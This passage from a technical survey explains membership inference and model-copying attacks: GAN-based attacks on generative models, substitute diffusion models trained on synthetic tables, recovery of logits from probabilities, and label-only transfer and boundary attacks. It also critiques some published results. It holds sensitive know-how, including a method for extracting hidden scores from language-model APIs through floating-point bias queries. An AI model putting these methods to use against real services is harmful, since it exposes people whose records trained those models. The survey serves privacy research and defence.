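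It is possible to work out what the best discriminator would return. Let p_data(x) be how likely x is under the training distribution, and p_G(x) how likely the generator is to produce it. For each x, the discriminator should choose the value of D(x) that maximizes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)), which is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)).

The best discriminator returns 0.75 for a record that is three times as likely in the training data as in the generator's output. If the generator matches the training data perfectly, the discriminator returns 0.5 for every record and cannot distinguish real records from generated ones.

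Attacks on classifiers can also use GANs. GANMIA, which Bai and colleagues presented in 2021, is an early example that targets black-box classifiers. Such an attacker could use a GAN for two separate purposes.

A GAN could make auxiliary data when real records are scarce. The attacker would train it on the few available records and then train local models on its output. Salem and colleagues point out that the search Shokri and colleagues used to make artificial records took an average of 156 queries per record and was practical only for data with yes-or-no features. A GAN needs no queries to the target and also works for images. However, it can learn about the distribution only from the records it trains on. With very few of them, it may produce near-copies or miss whole groups of people, and a thousand generated records would contain little more information than the originals.

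A generator could also help the attacker imitate the target's predictions. The attacker sends the generated records to the target and trains a substitute on the predictions it returns. These predictions serve as labels, so it doesn't matter that generated records may not come with correct ones. The records need only cover the kinds of input on which the attacker wants the substitute to match the target, and they need not look realistic to a person.

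### Copying a generative target

The target may itself be a generative model. Such a model returns neither a label nor a probability for the record being tested, so the attacker has no confidence score to compare with a threshold. The attacker can only generate samples from it and look for traces of the training data in them.

Hayes and colleagues proposed the first attack of this kind. Its black-box version has four steps:

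1. Collect samples from the target.
2. Train a local GAN, using those samples as its "real" data.
3. Discard the local generator and give every suspected record to the local discriminator.
4. Sort the records by the discriminator's output and name the top n as members, where n is the size of the target's training set.

The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture or have auxiliary data to train on, but must know n and have a pool of suspected records that includes the members.

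The formula for the best discriminator explains why the ranking might work. For the local GAN, the "real" data are the target's samples, so the best local discriminator would return

D(x) = p_target(x) / (p_target(x) + p_local(x)).

This score is high for records that the target is more likely than the local generator to produce. An overfitted target produces samples close to its training records too often. If the local generator has learned the general look of the data but not this bias, members will receive higher scores.

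The same formula implies that the attack would fail if the local generator reproduced the target's distribution exactly, including its excesses, because the best discriminator would then return 0.5 for members and non-members alike. Hayes and colleagues never came close to such an exact copy, and in their experiments with faces, the attack became more accurate as the local GAN's pictures improved. This is consistent with the formula, because a discriminator trained against a very poor generator only has to detect crude faults and learns little about the target.

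They tested the attack on three collections of pictures: Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of face photographs from the web; CIFAR-10; and retinal scans from people tested for diabetic eye disease. They trained the target on a random tenth of the pictures for LFW and CIFAR-10, and on the scans that showed disease for the retinal collection. In each case, the suspects were all the pictures in the collection.

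The table gives the best results against DCGAN, a GAN built for images. Precision and recall are equal because the attacker flags exactly as many records as there are members. The share of non-members wrongly flagged can be calculated from that value and the numbers of members and non-members.

| Collection | Members in the pool | Members found by guessing | Members found by the black-box attack | Non-members wrongly flagged | Members found with white-box access |
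|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 1,323 of 13,233 | 10% | 40% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,000 of 60,000 | 10% | 37% | 7% | 100% |
| Retinas | about 17,500 of 88,702 | 20% | 22% | 19% | 95% |

In the white-box version, the attacker uses the target's own discriminator instead of training a local one. Its near-perfect results show that these targets had memorized their training sets, so most of the members that the black-box attack missed were detectable. On the retinal images, the only medical dataset, the black-box attack was barely better than guessing.

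The attack was clearly better than chance on the other two collections, but 60% of the pictures it labelled as members on LFW were not members. The pool also favoured the attacker, since one picture in ten was a member. If only one in a hundred had been, the same true and false positive rates would make about 94% of those labels wrong.

Hayes and colleagues found that the ranking was more reliable near the top. In every setting, the top fifth of the named records contained the highest proportion of members, so an attacker could make fewer mistakes by naming fewer records. On LFW, the top fifth is 265 pictures, but a false positive rate of 0.1% would allow the attacker to wrongly name only 12 pictures in the whole collection. The tests did not measure how many members the attack finds at that rate.

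The local GAN was always a DCGAN, but Hayes and colleagues also attacked a target that combined a DCGAN with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses records and reconstructs them. This gives a limited test of how the attack performs when the architectures differ. On LFW the attack found 38% of members, almost the same as before, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 20% instead of 37%. The mismatch may not explain the drop, because the white-box attack, which trains no local model, was also less successful against the combined model.

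#### Attempts to add other data

Several variations failed, which helps show what the local GAN contributes. In the simplest, the attacker measured the distance from each suspected picture to the target's samples and labeled the closest pictures as members. This did no better than guessing on LFW or CIFAR-10. Two photographs can be close pixel by pixel just because their backgrounds are similar, so closeness of this kind isn't evidence of membership.

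Another variation gave the attacker a fifth of the non-members, the kind of auxiliary data most attackers are assumed to have. The attacker trained a discriminator to separate the target's samples from these known non-members, without a local generator. This also did no better than guessing. The discriminator may have learned to tell generated pictures from photographs, in which case it would have rejected members and non-members alike, since both are photographs. In the original attack, the discriminator compares two sets of generated pictures, so it can't rely on this difference.

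Hayes and colleagues also tried shadow training with GANs. They trained a shadow GAN on a tenth of the target's members and mixed its samples with the target's samples while training the local GAN. The attack then found only about 18% of LFW members, less than half as many as without the shadow GAN.

The attack worked much better when the attacker already knew 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members and trained the local discriminator on both. It then found 60% of members on LFW, 58% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on the retina images. But having part of the training set is a much stronger position than having similar data.

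The black-box attack needed little computing time but many queries. Training took about 42 minutes on one graphics card and used 1.6 million samples from the target, 32 in each of 50,000 steps. Hayes and colleagues estimated a cost of $2,352, based on the price Google then charged for queries to its image classifier. Limiting the number of samples per customer would make the attack slower or impossible, but a company that publishes a large synthetic data set gives the attacker the samples for free.

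#### Averages that looked reassuring

A generative model can look safe when attacks on it do poorly on average. Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (2023), criticized earlier attacks on generative models for either needing access to the model's internals or performing so poorly that they gave a false impression of privacy.

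Hu and Pang (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks against GANs by Leveraging Over-representation Regions*, describe an attack that concentrates on the records it can confidently identify as members. Against a well-trained GAN, the attack reached high precision even when its accuracy over all records was about 50%, the same as random guessing.

### Substitutes trained on released synthetic tables

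Organizations that cannot share sensitive records sometimes publish synthetic ones instead. Diffusion models are now the leading generators for tables of personal data. In *FERMI*, Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026) attacked these models by training substitutes on the published synthetic tables.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes a record x₀, picks a noise level t, and mixes the record with random noise ε:

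x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

The number a_t is close to 1 at low noise levels, where the record is almost intact, and close to 0 at high ones. A neural network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise ε, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a new record, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

The loss is usually lower on records from the training set, and an attacker with white-box access can measure it directly. The attacker adds noise to the suspected record at several levels, repeats this with different random noise, and passes the resulting losses to an attack classifier trained on examples from shadow models.

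An attacker who has only the published synthetic table cannot compute the target's loss. Mahyar and colleagues therefore train a new diffusion model on that table and measure the new model's loss instead, a technique they took from the winning entry in a contest on attacking diffusion models. The idea is that the target produces more rows that resemble its members, so a substitute trained on those rows will remove noise from the members more accurately.

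Here the substitute stands in for the target, and the attacker never compares it with the target's output. A more faithful copy would preserve more of the target's excesses, so a perfect copy would not be a problem as it is in LOGAN.

#### Using linked tables

FERMI adds information from linked tables. A database might link each person in one table to a household in another. Diffusion models trained on the joined tables often leak more about their members than models trained on a single table. But an attacker may have a row about a person and know nothing about that person's household.

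The attacker's auxiliary data do include the links, so the attacker can estimate what is missing. The attacker trains some shadow models on a single table and others on the joined tables, then computes each auxiliary record's losses under both sets of models. The attacker also trains another network, the mapper, to predict the joined-table losses from the single-table ones. To test a suspected person, the attacker computes that person's single-table losses, runs them through the mapper, and gives the result to the attack classifier.

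Mahyar and colleagues tested the black-box version on the generator TabDDPM, using Californian census data. They used ten shadow models and five target models, and for each target they tried to identify 100 members among 200 records. The table compares FERMI with two other attacks, one that uses a single table throughout and one that has the joined tables throughout. The joined-table attack sets an upper limit for FERMI, since the mapper can at best reproduce the joined-table losses.

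| Attack | White-box: TPR at 10% FPR | White-box: TPR at 1% FPR | Black-box: TPR at 10% FPR | Black-box: TPR at 1% FPR | Black-box: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single table | 64.0% | 45.6% | 34.8% | 25.0% | 0.687 |
| FERMI | 72.2% | 49.6% | 42.4% | 29.2% | 0.725 |
| Joined tables | 99.2% | 90.8% | 49.6% | about 42% | 0.755 |

In the single-table rows, at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 45.6% of members when it measured the target's own loss and 25.0% when it measured the substitute's. The attack therefore found more than half as many members with the substitute, although the substitute trained on the synthetic table and never on a real record. The drop was larger with joined tables, where the attack found 90.8% of members with white-box access and about 42% without it.

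The mapper's contribution is less certain. It raised the black-box AUC by 0.038, the same size as the standard deviation of FERMI's AUC across the five targets. It raised the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10% by more, from 34.8% to 42.4%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for FERMI.

Unlike the LOGAN results, these test results include true positive rates at low false positive rates, but the groups were small. With 100 non-members for each target, a false positive rate of 1% means that one non-member was mistaken for a member, and a rate of 0.1% cannot be measured.

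The choice of target matters even more. TabDDPM was the only generator that Mahyar and colleagues attacked through substitutes, and in the single-table white-box tests it leaked more than the other two on all three data sets. On the same census data, the single-table white-box attack found 20.8% of TabDiff's members at a false positive rate of 1%. White-box FERMI, however, found 55.0% against TabDiff, more than the 49.6% it found against TabDDPM. Against TabSyn, which compresses each row before adding noise, the single-table attack found 1.0%, the same as guessing would.

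## How are a model's logits recovered and copied?

An attacker who copies a diffusion model has only its samples to learn from. A classifier usually returns a probability for every class, and a substitute model can learn from all of these probabilities. Attacks that copy classifiers this way are based on distillation, a technique for shrinking large models that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

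### Why scores teach more than labels

A label gives the student only the class the teacher ranked highest. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that the small probabilities the teacher assigns to the other classes are also informative. For example, a teacher may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Both images have the label "2", but the probabilities show which one looks more like a 3.

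They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test pictures, and a small one trained on labels made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's scores, it made 74. In another test they removed every 3 from the small network's training data, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the large network's scores on other digits. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 test 3s, and 98.6% of them after they raised its score for "3" by a fixed amount.

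A membership attacker cares more about what the target has memorised about particular records than about what it has learned about digits in general. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated memorisation by training a teacher on random facts alone. They randomly assigned 6,000 sequences of random numbers to 1,000 classes, and trained the teacher, a classifier built on GPT-2, until it had memorised them. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences. On the remaining sequences, the students predicted the memorised class 21%, 52% and 65% of the time, respectively, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

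An attacker can copy a two-class linear classifier exactly from its logits. The logit is a weighted sum of the input's d features, so each query that returns a logit gives one equation, and d independent queries are enough to solve for all d weights. The copy includes everything the target memorised. A label gives only an inequality, because it shows which side of the boundary the input is on but not how far away it is. Behrens and Zdeborová used 1,600 features and a teacher that had memorised random labels for about 2,000 records. A student trained on the teacher's logits for four fifths of the records gave the right label for at least 99% of the rest.

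In these experiments the student trained on part of the teacher's own training set, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. This makes no difference in the linear case, where any independent inputs are enough, but it may matter for neural networks.

Probabilities also helped in an actual membership attack. Du and colleagues trained their attack's local models on different versions of the target's output. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 2.03% of CIFAR-10 members with labels alone and 3.42% with probabilities.

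### From probabilities back to logits

Some copying methods compare logits, but most services return probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln p_k = z_k − ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The last term is the same for every class, so the log probabilities equal the logits minus an unknown constant. They give the exact difference between any two logits, but determining the constant requires an extra assumption.

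Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, assumed that the logits sum to zero when they copied image classifiers using only artificial queries. Galichin and colleagues do the same in their membership attack. The formula then becomes

z_k = ln p_k − (ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)/K.

Suppose the target returns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their logarithms are −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61, with a mean of −2.37. Subtracting the mean gives logits of about 2.27, −0.04 and −2.23. Softening them at a temperature of 4 gives probabilities of about 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17.

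The softening step doesn't depend on the assumption, because softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits. The attacker could get the same three numbers by raising each probability to the power of 1/4 and rescaling them to add up to one. An attack that only softens the target's logits therefore works just as well on a target that returns probabilities.

The assumption that the logits sum to zero is only approximately true. If the logits were 4, 2 and 0, the formula would return 2, 0 and −2. Trained networks usually come much closer to a zero sum, because each step with the standard training loss pushes the correct class's logit up by exactly as much as it pushes the others down in total, so the loss doesn't move all the logits together. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) found sums close to zero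 in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Galichin and colleagues checked, the largest average sum was 0.12, an error of about 0.012 per logit.

Galichin and colleagues also ran their attack, which uses distilled models as a baseline, once with the true logits and once with recovered ones. They found no significant difference, whether or not the local models had the target's architecture. They tested only MobileNet-V2 targets on CIFAR-10, but the result should hold more widely because their attack scores a record by its probabilities, which don't change if the recovered logits are all off by the same constant.

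#### When the constant leaks, and when more is missing

An attacker can find the constant in some language-model services that let a customer add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens and then return only the winning token. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) does this by exploiting how computers round numbers. The gap between neighbouring storable numbers doubles at each power of two, so the same sum may round differently on either side of 32. The attacker picks biases that push two tokens' scores up to such a boundary, and works out the original scores from which token wins. Under the paper's assumptions about the arithmetic, at most 52 queries recover both scores exactly. An extended version succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of three common serving programs. Finding the constant helps an attacker who wants the model's internal weights, but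 it doesn't help a membership attack that uses probabilities.

Rounded or missing probabilities are a bigger problem. If a service rounds to two decimal places, a probability shown as 0.01 may be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. In the example above, the third logit could then be anywhere from −2.7 to −2.0, even if the other two probabilities were exact. If a probability is shown as 0.00, its logit can't be calculated from that value, because zero has no logarithm.

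Other services return scores for only the top few classes or tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out how much this hides. If a service shows K of V scores and no hidden score is above τ, the hidden tokens can together hold a probability of up to

(V − K)·exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K)·exp(τ)),

where Z is the sum of exp(score) over the visible tokens. With logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the last one hidden, an attacker who knows only that it is at most 2 must allow for a probability of up to 0.107, when the true value is 0.016. With tens of thousands of hidden tokens, the uncertainty can be far larger.

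Shokri and colleagues found that cutting the output to three probabilities did not weaken their attack, but they trained their shadow models on true labels. Cutting the output can do more harm to a substitute, which is trained on the target's outputs. When Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest values in the teacher's outputs to zero, the student recovered less of what the teacher had memorised.

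Labels alone reveal the least about a model's logits. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) notes that multiplying all logits by the same positive number changes no label. For example, logits of (4, 2, 0) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) both give the first class as the label, but its probability is 0.87 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. An attacker who sees only the label therefore can't see the model's confidence, which most membership attacks depend on.

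### Two ways to match the scores

To train a substitute, the attacker needs a loss that measures how far its scores are from the target's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of softened probabilities:

T² · Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

Here p_k and q_k are the probabilities of class k from the target and the substitute, both at temperature T. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. The alternative is to add up the squared differences between the logits:

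Σ (s_k − z_k)²,

where s_k is the substitute's logit and z_k the target's.

The target returned probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the table applies both losses to three imperfect copies of it. The logits of the first two copies sum to zero.

| Copy | KL loss, T = 1 | KL loss, T = 4 | Squared error on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.38 |
| Returns 0.908, 0.091, 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.33 | 3.56 |
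| Returns the right probabilities, but every logit is 1 too high | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the KL loss is higher for the first copy, because it is wrong about the likely classes. At a temperature of 4, the second copy's loss is five times the first's, because it makes the third class ten times too unlikely. Raising the temperature gives more weight to classes to which the target assigns low probability. Squared error gives them even more weight, and it also penalises the third copy, even though its answers are perfect.

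Hinton and colleagues showed that the two losses become equivalent at high temperatures if both sets of logits sum to zero. Kim and colleagues dropped that condition. With d_k for the difference s_k − z_k, they found that the KL loss approaches

(1/2K) · [Σ d_k² − (Σ d_k)²/K],

apart from a constant. The first term in the brackets is the squared error. The second cancels the part of it that comes from a common shift, which is why the third copy has no KL loss at any temperature. At the other extreme, as the temperature approaches zero, the KL loss only checks whether the two models choose the same class.

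Kim and colleagues compared the losses by how accurate the student became. On CIFAR-100, a small student trained on labels classified 72.7% of new pictures correctly. With the KL loss it reached 72.9% at a temperature of 1 and 75.2% at 20, and with squared error it reached 75.5%. But when the teacher was poor, squared error did worst. With a teacher that was right about only 54% of its own training pictures, the student reached 49.2% with squared error and 52.1% with the KL loss at a temperature of 0.5. Squared error also did worse on ImageNet, which is much larger.

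These tests measure the student's accuracy, whereas an attacker wants fidelity, meaning that the substitute's outputs match the target's even when the target is wrong. Copying a poor teacher's mistakes therefore increases a student's fidelity while making it less accurate. Training with squared error also brought the student's logits closest to the teacher's on the training pictures, so an attacker has some reason to prefer it.

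A copy that closely matches a model's logits may still not acquire all of the model's abilities. Nie and colleagues distilled a language model that had a private skill in mathematical reasoning. Training on the model's full logits closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence but transferred only 56% of the skill, while training on text the model had generated transferred 96%.

Tests on membership attacks give little support for using high temperatures. Galichin and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 helped when the local models had the target's architecture and made no difference when they didn't. A temperature of 10 was no better than 1 when the architectures matched, and clearly worse when they differed. Using squared error improved the attack in both cases. They suggest that high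 temperatures do harm by letting the substitute's logits all shift by the same amount. This can't be the direct cause, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, though it might disturb training in some other way. In the attack by Du and colleagues, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changed the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 3.42% to 3.41%.

### ℓ-Leaks, an attack built on copied logits

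Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ℓ-Leaks*, reported a much larger benefit from softening. They wanted an attack that didn't require knowing the target's architecture, and reasoned that a local model of any design would work if it learned to behave like the target. Their attack has four steps.

1. Send the auxiliary records to the target and collect its logits.
2. Soften the logits with a temperature. The researchers call this "MI-Softmax" and derive it from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, but it is ordinary temperature scaling, the same formula that Hinton and colleagues had used.
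3. Train the substitute on a weighted sum of two losses. One is the KL loss between its softened probabilities and the target's. The other is cross-entropy, the standard loss for learning the true labels.
4. Finish as in shadow training, with the substitute in place of the shadow models: train an attack classifier on the substitute's outputs and apply it to the target's answer for the suspected record.

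The substitute therefore mainly serves as a source of labelled examples. Li and colleagues also argue that the substitute will be unusually confident about the target's members, which would make it useful as a stand-in. To support this, they compared the substitute's loss on members and non-members of the target's training set, none of which it had trained on, and found a "more prominent" difference than in an ordinary shadow model. But an ordinary shadow model learns nothing from the target, so if it shows any difference, the two groups of pictures probably differ in some way other than membership.

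The target model was always LeNet-5, a small, early neural network for classifying images. The table compares the F1 scores of three versions of the attack.

| Data | Shadow model, true labels | Substitute, no softening | Substitute, softened | Share of members at which naming everyone scores as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 74% |
| Texas-100 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 67% |
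| MNIST | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 90% |

Copying the target without softening raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03. Nearly all the improvement came from the temperature, whose value the researchers don't report. An increase in F1 from 0.65 to 0.91 is hard to reconcile with the small and inconsistent effects of temperature in the later attacks.

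The substitute's design made little difference. Li and colleagues compared VGG, a deep picture classifier, with a plain fully connected network. On CIFAR-100, the simpler network lowered F1 by 0.022 on average and by at most 0.04. This agrees with what Salem and colleagues found for shadow models.

#### The test without the digit 2

To show that the substitute had learned from the target, Li and colleagues removed every 2 from the substitute's MNIST training data, much as Hinton and colleagues did with 3s. They report that the substitute made 176 errors on the test set, 112 of them on the 1,032 pictures of 2s. After they raised its score for "2" by a fixed amount, it made 89 errors, 75 of them on 2s.

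Two of the paper's percentages are wrong. With 112 errors, the substitute recognised 89.1% of the 2s, but the paper gives 82.5%. With 75 errors, it recognised 92.7%, but the paper gives 88.7%.

The other mistake is more serious. These counts show errors on the other nine digits falling from 64 to 14. Raising the score for "2" can only change answers to "2", which is always wrong for another digit, so those errors can't fall. In the original experiment, they rose from 73 to 95. The counts would make sense if the substitute had made 14 errors on 2s and 75 on other digits, so the researchers may have swapped the two numbers. The finding that a substitute can learn a missing digit is still credible, because Hinton and colleagues had already shown it.

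#### What the F1 scores can mean

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tested records were members. An attacker who calls every record a member finds all the members, and the precision equals their share p. The F1 score is then

F1 = 2p/(1 + p).

This gives 0.67 when half the records are members and 0.91 when five sixths are. Li and colleagues don't state p for any of their tests. The last column of the table shows the value of p at which this useless attack would match theirs.

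On MNIST, the data split makes a high share plausible. The target trained on 15,000 pictures and the substitute on the other 45,000 in the official training set. The attack classifier then learned from those 45,000 pictures, labelled "in", and the 10,000 official test pictures, labelled "out". Calling every record in that set a member would give an F1 of 0.90. If the final test used the target's 15,000 members and the 10,000 test pictures, doing the same would give 0.75.

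The two weaker versions of the attack have F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.65, lower than labeling every example a member would score even in a test with equal groups. So the rise to 0.91 could be partly due to the attack classifier labeling more examples as members, without being better at telling members from non-members. If the groups were equal, an F1 of 0.91 would mean a balanced accuracy of at least 90%.

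That would be extraordinary for MNIST. The imitative attack that Du and colleagues published three years later had a balanced accuracy of 54.14% on MNIST, tested on 11,667 members and as many non-members. The twelve other attacks they tested under the same conditions scored between 50.3% and 53.2%. With equal groups and a balanced accuracy of 54.14%, F1 can't exceed 0.69.

Both targets generalized well. LeNet-5 classified 99.1% of new digits correctly, so its generalization gap was at most 0.9 points. The ResNet50 that Du and colleagues attacked classified 100.0% of its training digits and 99.5% of new ones correctly. But the targets differed in ways that could matter. ResNet50 was trained with weight decay and randomly altered images, which both reduce overfitting, and LeNet-5 may have been more overconfident about its training digits than its accuracy suggests.

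The share of members could account for the whole difference, but reused pictures may also have contributed. The target, the substitute and the attack classifier together used all 70,000 MNIST pictures. Unless the researchers held some back, which they don't mention, the attacker had already used the pictures that served as non-members in the final test. If those non-members were the 10,000 test pictures, the attack classifier had already learned to label the substitute's outputs on them "out". A substitute that copied the target more closely would give outputs more like the target's on the same pictures, so the attack could improve with fidelity even if the target leaked nothing. Any systematic difference between MNIST's official training and test pictures would help the attack too. Du and colleagues avoided both problems by drawing members and non-members at random from a pool that the non-adaptive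 attacker never used.

Access to logits is an unlikely explanation. When Du and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities in their own attack, its balanced accuracy on MNIST rose only from 54.14% to 54.22%.

The CIFAR scores are easier to believe, because small networks tend to overfit those images badly. But they are weaker evidence that copying helps, because Salem and colleagues had done just as well with a single shadow model against a heavily overfitted CIFAR-100 classifier.

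## What can a copy do when the model returns only a label?

When the target model returns only the predicted class, the attacker can't see the model's confidence. But the label still shows whether the model was right, and that alone reveals something about membership.

### The correctness baseline

The simplest label-only attack sends the record to the target and calls it a member if the target classifies it correctly. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) credit this attack to Yeom and colleagues and treat it as the baseline for other label-only attacks.

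Its accuracy depends only on the generalization gap. The attack is right about a member whenever the target classifies that member correctly, which happens at the rate of the training accuracy. It is right about a non-member whenever the target gets that record wrong. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy is the average of the two rates:

(acc_train + 1 − acc_test) / 2 = 1/2 + (acc_train − acc_test) / 2.

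The ResNet50 that Du and colleagues attacked had a gap of 9.3 points, so the baseline would score 54.7% against it. It would also misclassify 90.4% of non-members as members, because the target labels that share of new pictures correctly. The attacker can't make the rule stricter to avoid these mistakes, since a label is either right or wrong.

For a yes-or-no rule like this one, AUC equals balanced accuracy. If a paper reports an AUC of 0.815 for the baseline, the target model's training accuracy must have been 63 points above its test accuracy.

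### The transfer attack

In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, Li and Zhang (2020) proposed a four-stage transfer attack that uses a substitute model in place of the target.

1. Send every auxiliary record to the target and replace its label with the target's answer.
2. Choose an architecture suited to the task, such as a convolutional network for pictures. It doesn't have to match the target's.
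3. Train the substitute on the relabelled records.
4. Give the suspected record to the substitute and compute the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the substitute assigns to the record's true label. If the loss is below a threshold, call the record a member.

The substitute provides the probabilities that the target doesn't return. To set the threshold, the attacker can hold back some auxiliary records and measure the losses of these known non-members.

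Li and Zhang tested the attack on four image datasets. For each dataset, they trained six target models on training sets of different sizes, because smaller training sets lead to more overfitting.

| Data | Target's training records | Auxiliary records | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 to 3,000 | 46,000 | Better |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100 to 600 | 38,109 | Better |
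| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 to 7,000 | 42,000 | About the same |
| Face (photographs of 19 people) | 100 to 350 | 1,417 | About the same |

The transfer attack had an AUC of 0.94 against the most overfitted CIFAR-10 target, which was trained on only 100 pictures, while the baseline had 0.815. The advantage was smaller against a CIFAR-10 target trained on 1,500 pictures, where the transfer attack had 0.750 and the baseline 0.705. The two attacks were practically equal against a Face target trained on 250 pictures, at 0.666 and 0.665.

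Li and Zhang attribute the failures on CIFAR-100 and Face to a relative shortage of auxiliary data. The most overfitted CIFAR-10 target had 460 auxiliary pictures for each member, while the largest Face training set had only four. To test this, they attacked one CIFAR-100 target, trained on 7,000 pictures, with between 5,000 and 42,000 auxiliary pictures. The attack improved as the auxiliary set grew. The target had 3.84 million parameters, and varying the substitute's size from 0.86 million to 4.86 million did little harm to the attack.

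More auxiliary data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The smallest CIFAR-100 training set had 21 auxiliary pictures for each member, compared with 15 for the largest CIFAR-10 training set. A label also gives less information about the target's behaviour when there are 100 classes.

#### Membership, or records that are easy for any model?

A record can also have a low loss because it is easy to classify. Li and Zhang split members and non-members at random, so neither group should be easier on average. With 100 pictures in each group, chance would typically move a useless attack's AUC by about 0.04 from 0.5, so it can't explain an AUC of 0.94.

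For a single record, difficulty is still confounded with membership. A second local model could serve as a control to separate them, with the same architecture and the same auxiliary pictures but trained on their true labels. This shadow model's AUC on the same records would show how much of the result came from an uneven split, and its loss on each record would show how hard that record is. Li and Zhang don't run this control. They train a shadow model on true labels, but they use it to train an attack classifier that takes the target's probabilities as input.

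Much of the substitute's signal probably comes from the target's mistakes. A target with a gap of 63 points gets at least 63% of new pictures wrong. A substitute that has learned from 46,000 of the target's answers will repeat many of those mistakes, and its loss on the true label will be high for those pictures. In effect, the substitute turns the baseline's yes-or-no answer into a graded score. This would explain why, in Li and Zhang's tests, the loss worked better than the substitute's highest probability or its entropy, neither of which depends on the true label.

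Their plot of one CIFAR-10 substitute fits this explanation. Misclassified non-members had much higher losses than any other records. Among correctly classified records, members still tended to lie farther from the class boundaries, but the difference was much smaller than in the target. This difference is more interesting because the baseline can't tell these records apart. It could come from the indirect leakage through answers to other queries described earlier.

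Li and Zhang also estimated how much random noise it takes to change a model's answer for a picture. For 11 of 12 substitutes, it took more noise on average for the target's members than for non-members, although no substitute had trained on either group. The averages include misclassified pictures, so they don't isolate the subtler effect either.

### Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

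The other main approach needs no copy. The attacker changes the record little by little until the target's label changes, and uses the size of the smallest change that does this as a measure of confidence. That size is the record's distance to the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the target switches from one class to another.

In a two-class linear model, a record's distance from the decision boundary carries the same information as the probability. With weights w and bias b, a record x has a logit of w·x + b and lies |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from the boundary. If ‖w‖ is 5, a record with a logit of 2 has a probability of 0.88 and lies 0.4 from the boundary, and one with a logit of 4 has a probability of 0.98 and lies 0.8 from it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that the relationship roughly holds for neural networks too, because they behave almost linearly close to the data.

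Both research teams used HopSkipJump, an algorithm for fooling classifiers, to find a record's distance from the decision boundary using labels alone. It starts from an input that the target assigns to another class, then moves along the boundary towards the record. The attacker calls the record a member if the final distance exceeds a threshold. A record that the target misclassifies has a distance of zero.

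Li and Zhang compared this boundary attack with the transfer attack and with Salem and colleagues' method, which uses the target's probabilities. The table shows their AUCs.

| Target | Baseline | Transfer attack | Boundary attack | Attack on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,500 training pictures | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.866 |
| Face, 250 training pictures | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.862 | 0.755 |

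The boundary attack recovered far more than the substitute did. Choquette-Choo and colleagues likewise found that distances were about as informative as probabilities. For data other than images, they added random noise to each record and counted how often the target still gave the right label. The table shows the accuracy of their attacks.

| Data | Baseline | Attack on probabilities | Boundary or noise attack |
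|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Purchase-100 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas-100 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Location (places people visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the baseline accounts for most of the attack's accuracy. The target's training accuracy was 67 points higher than its test accuracy. Thousands of extra queries raised the attack's accuracy by only 4.5 points over the baseline, compared with 20 points on the shopping data. These figures are averages, not true positive rates at a low false positive rate.

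#### What the queries cost

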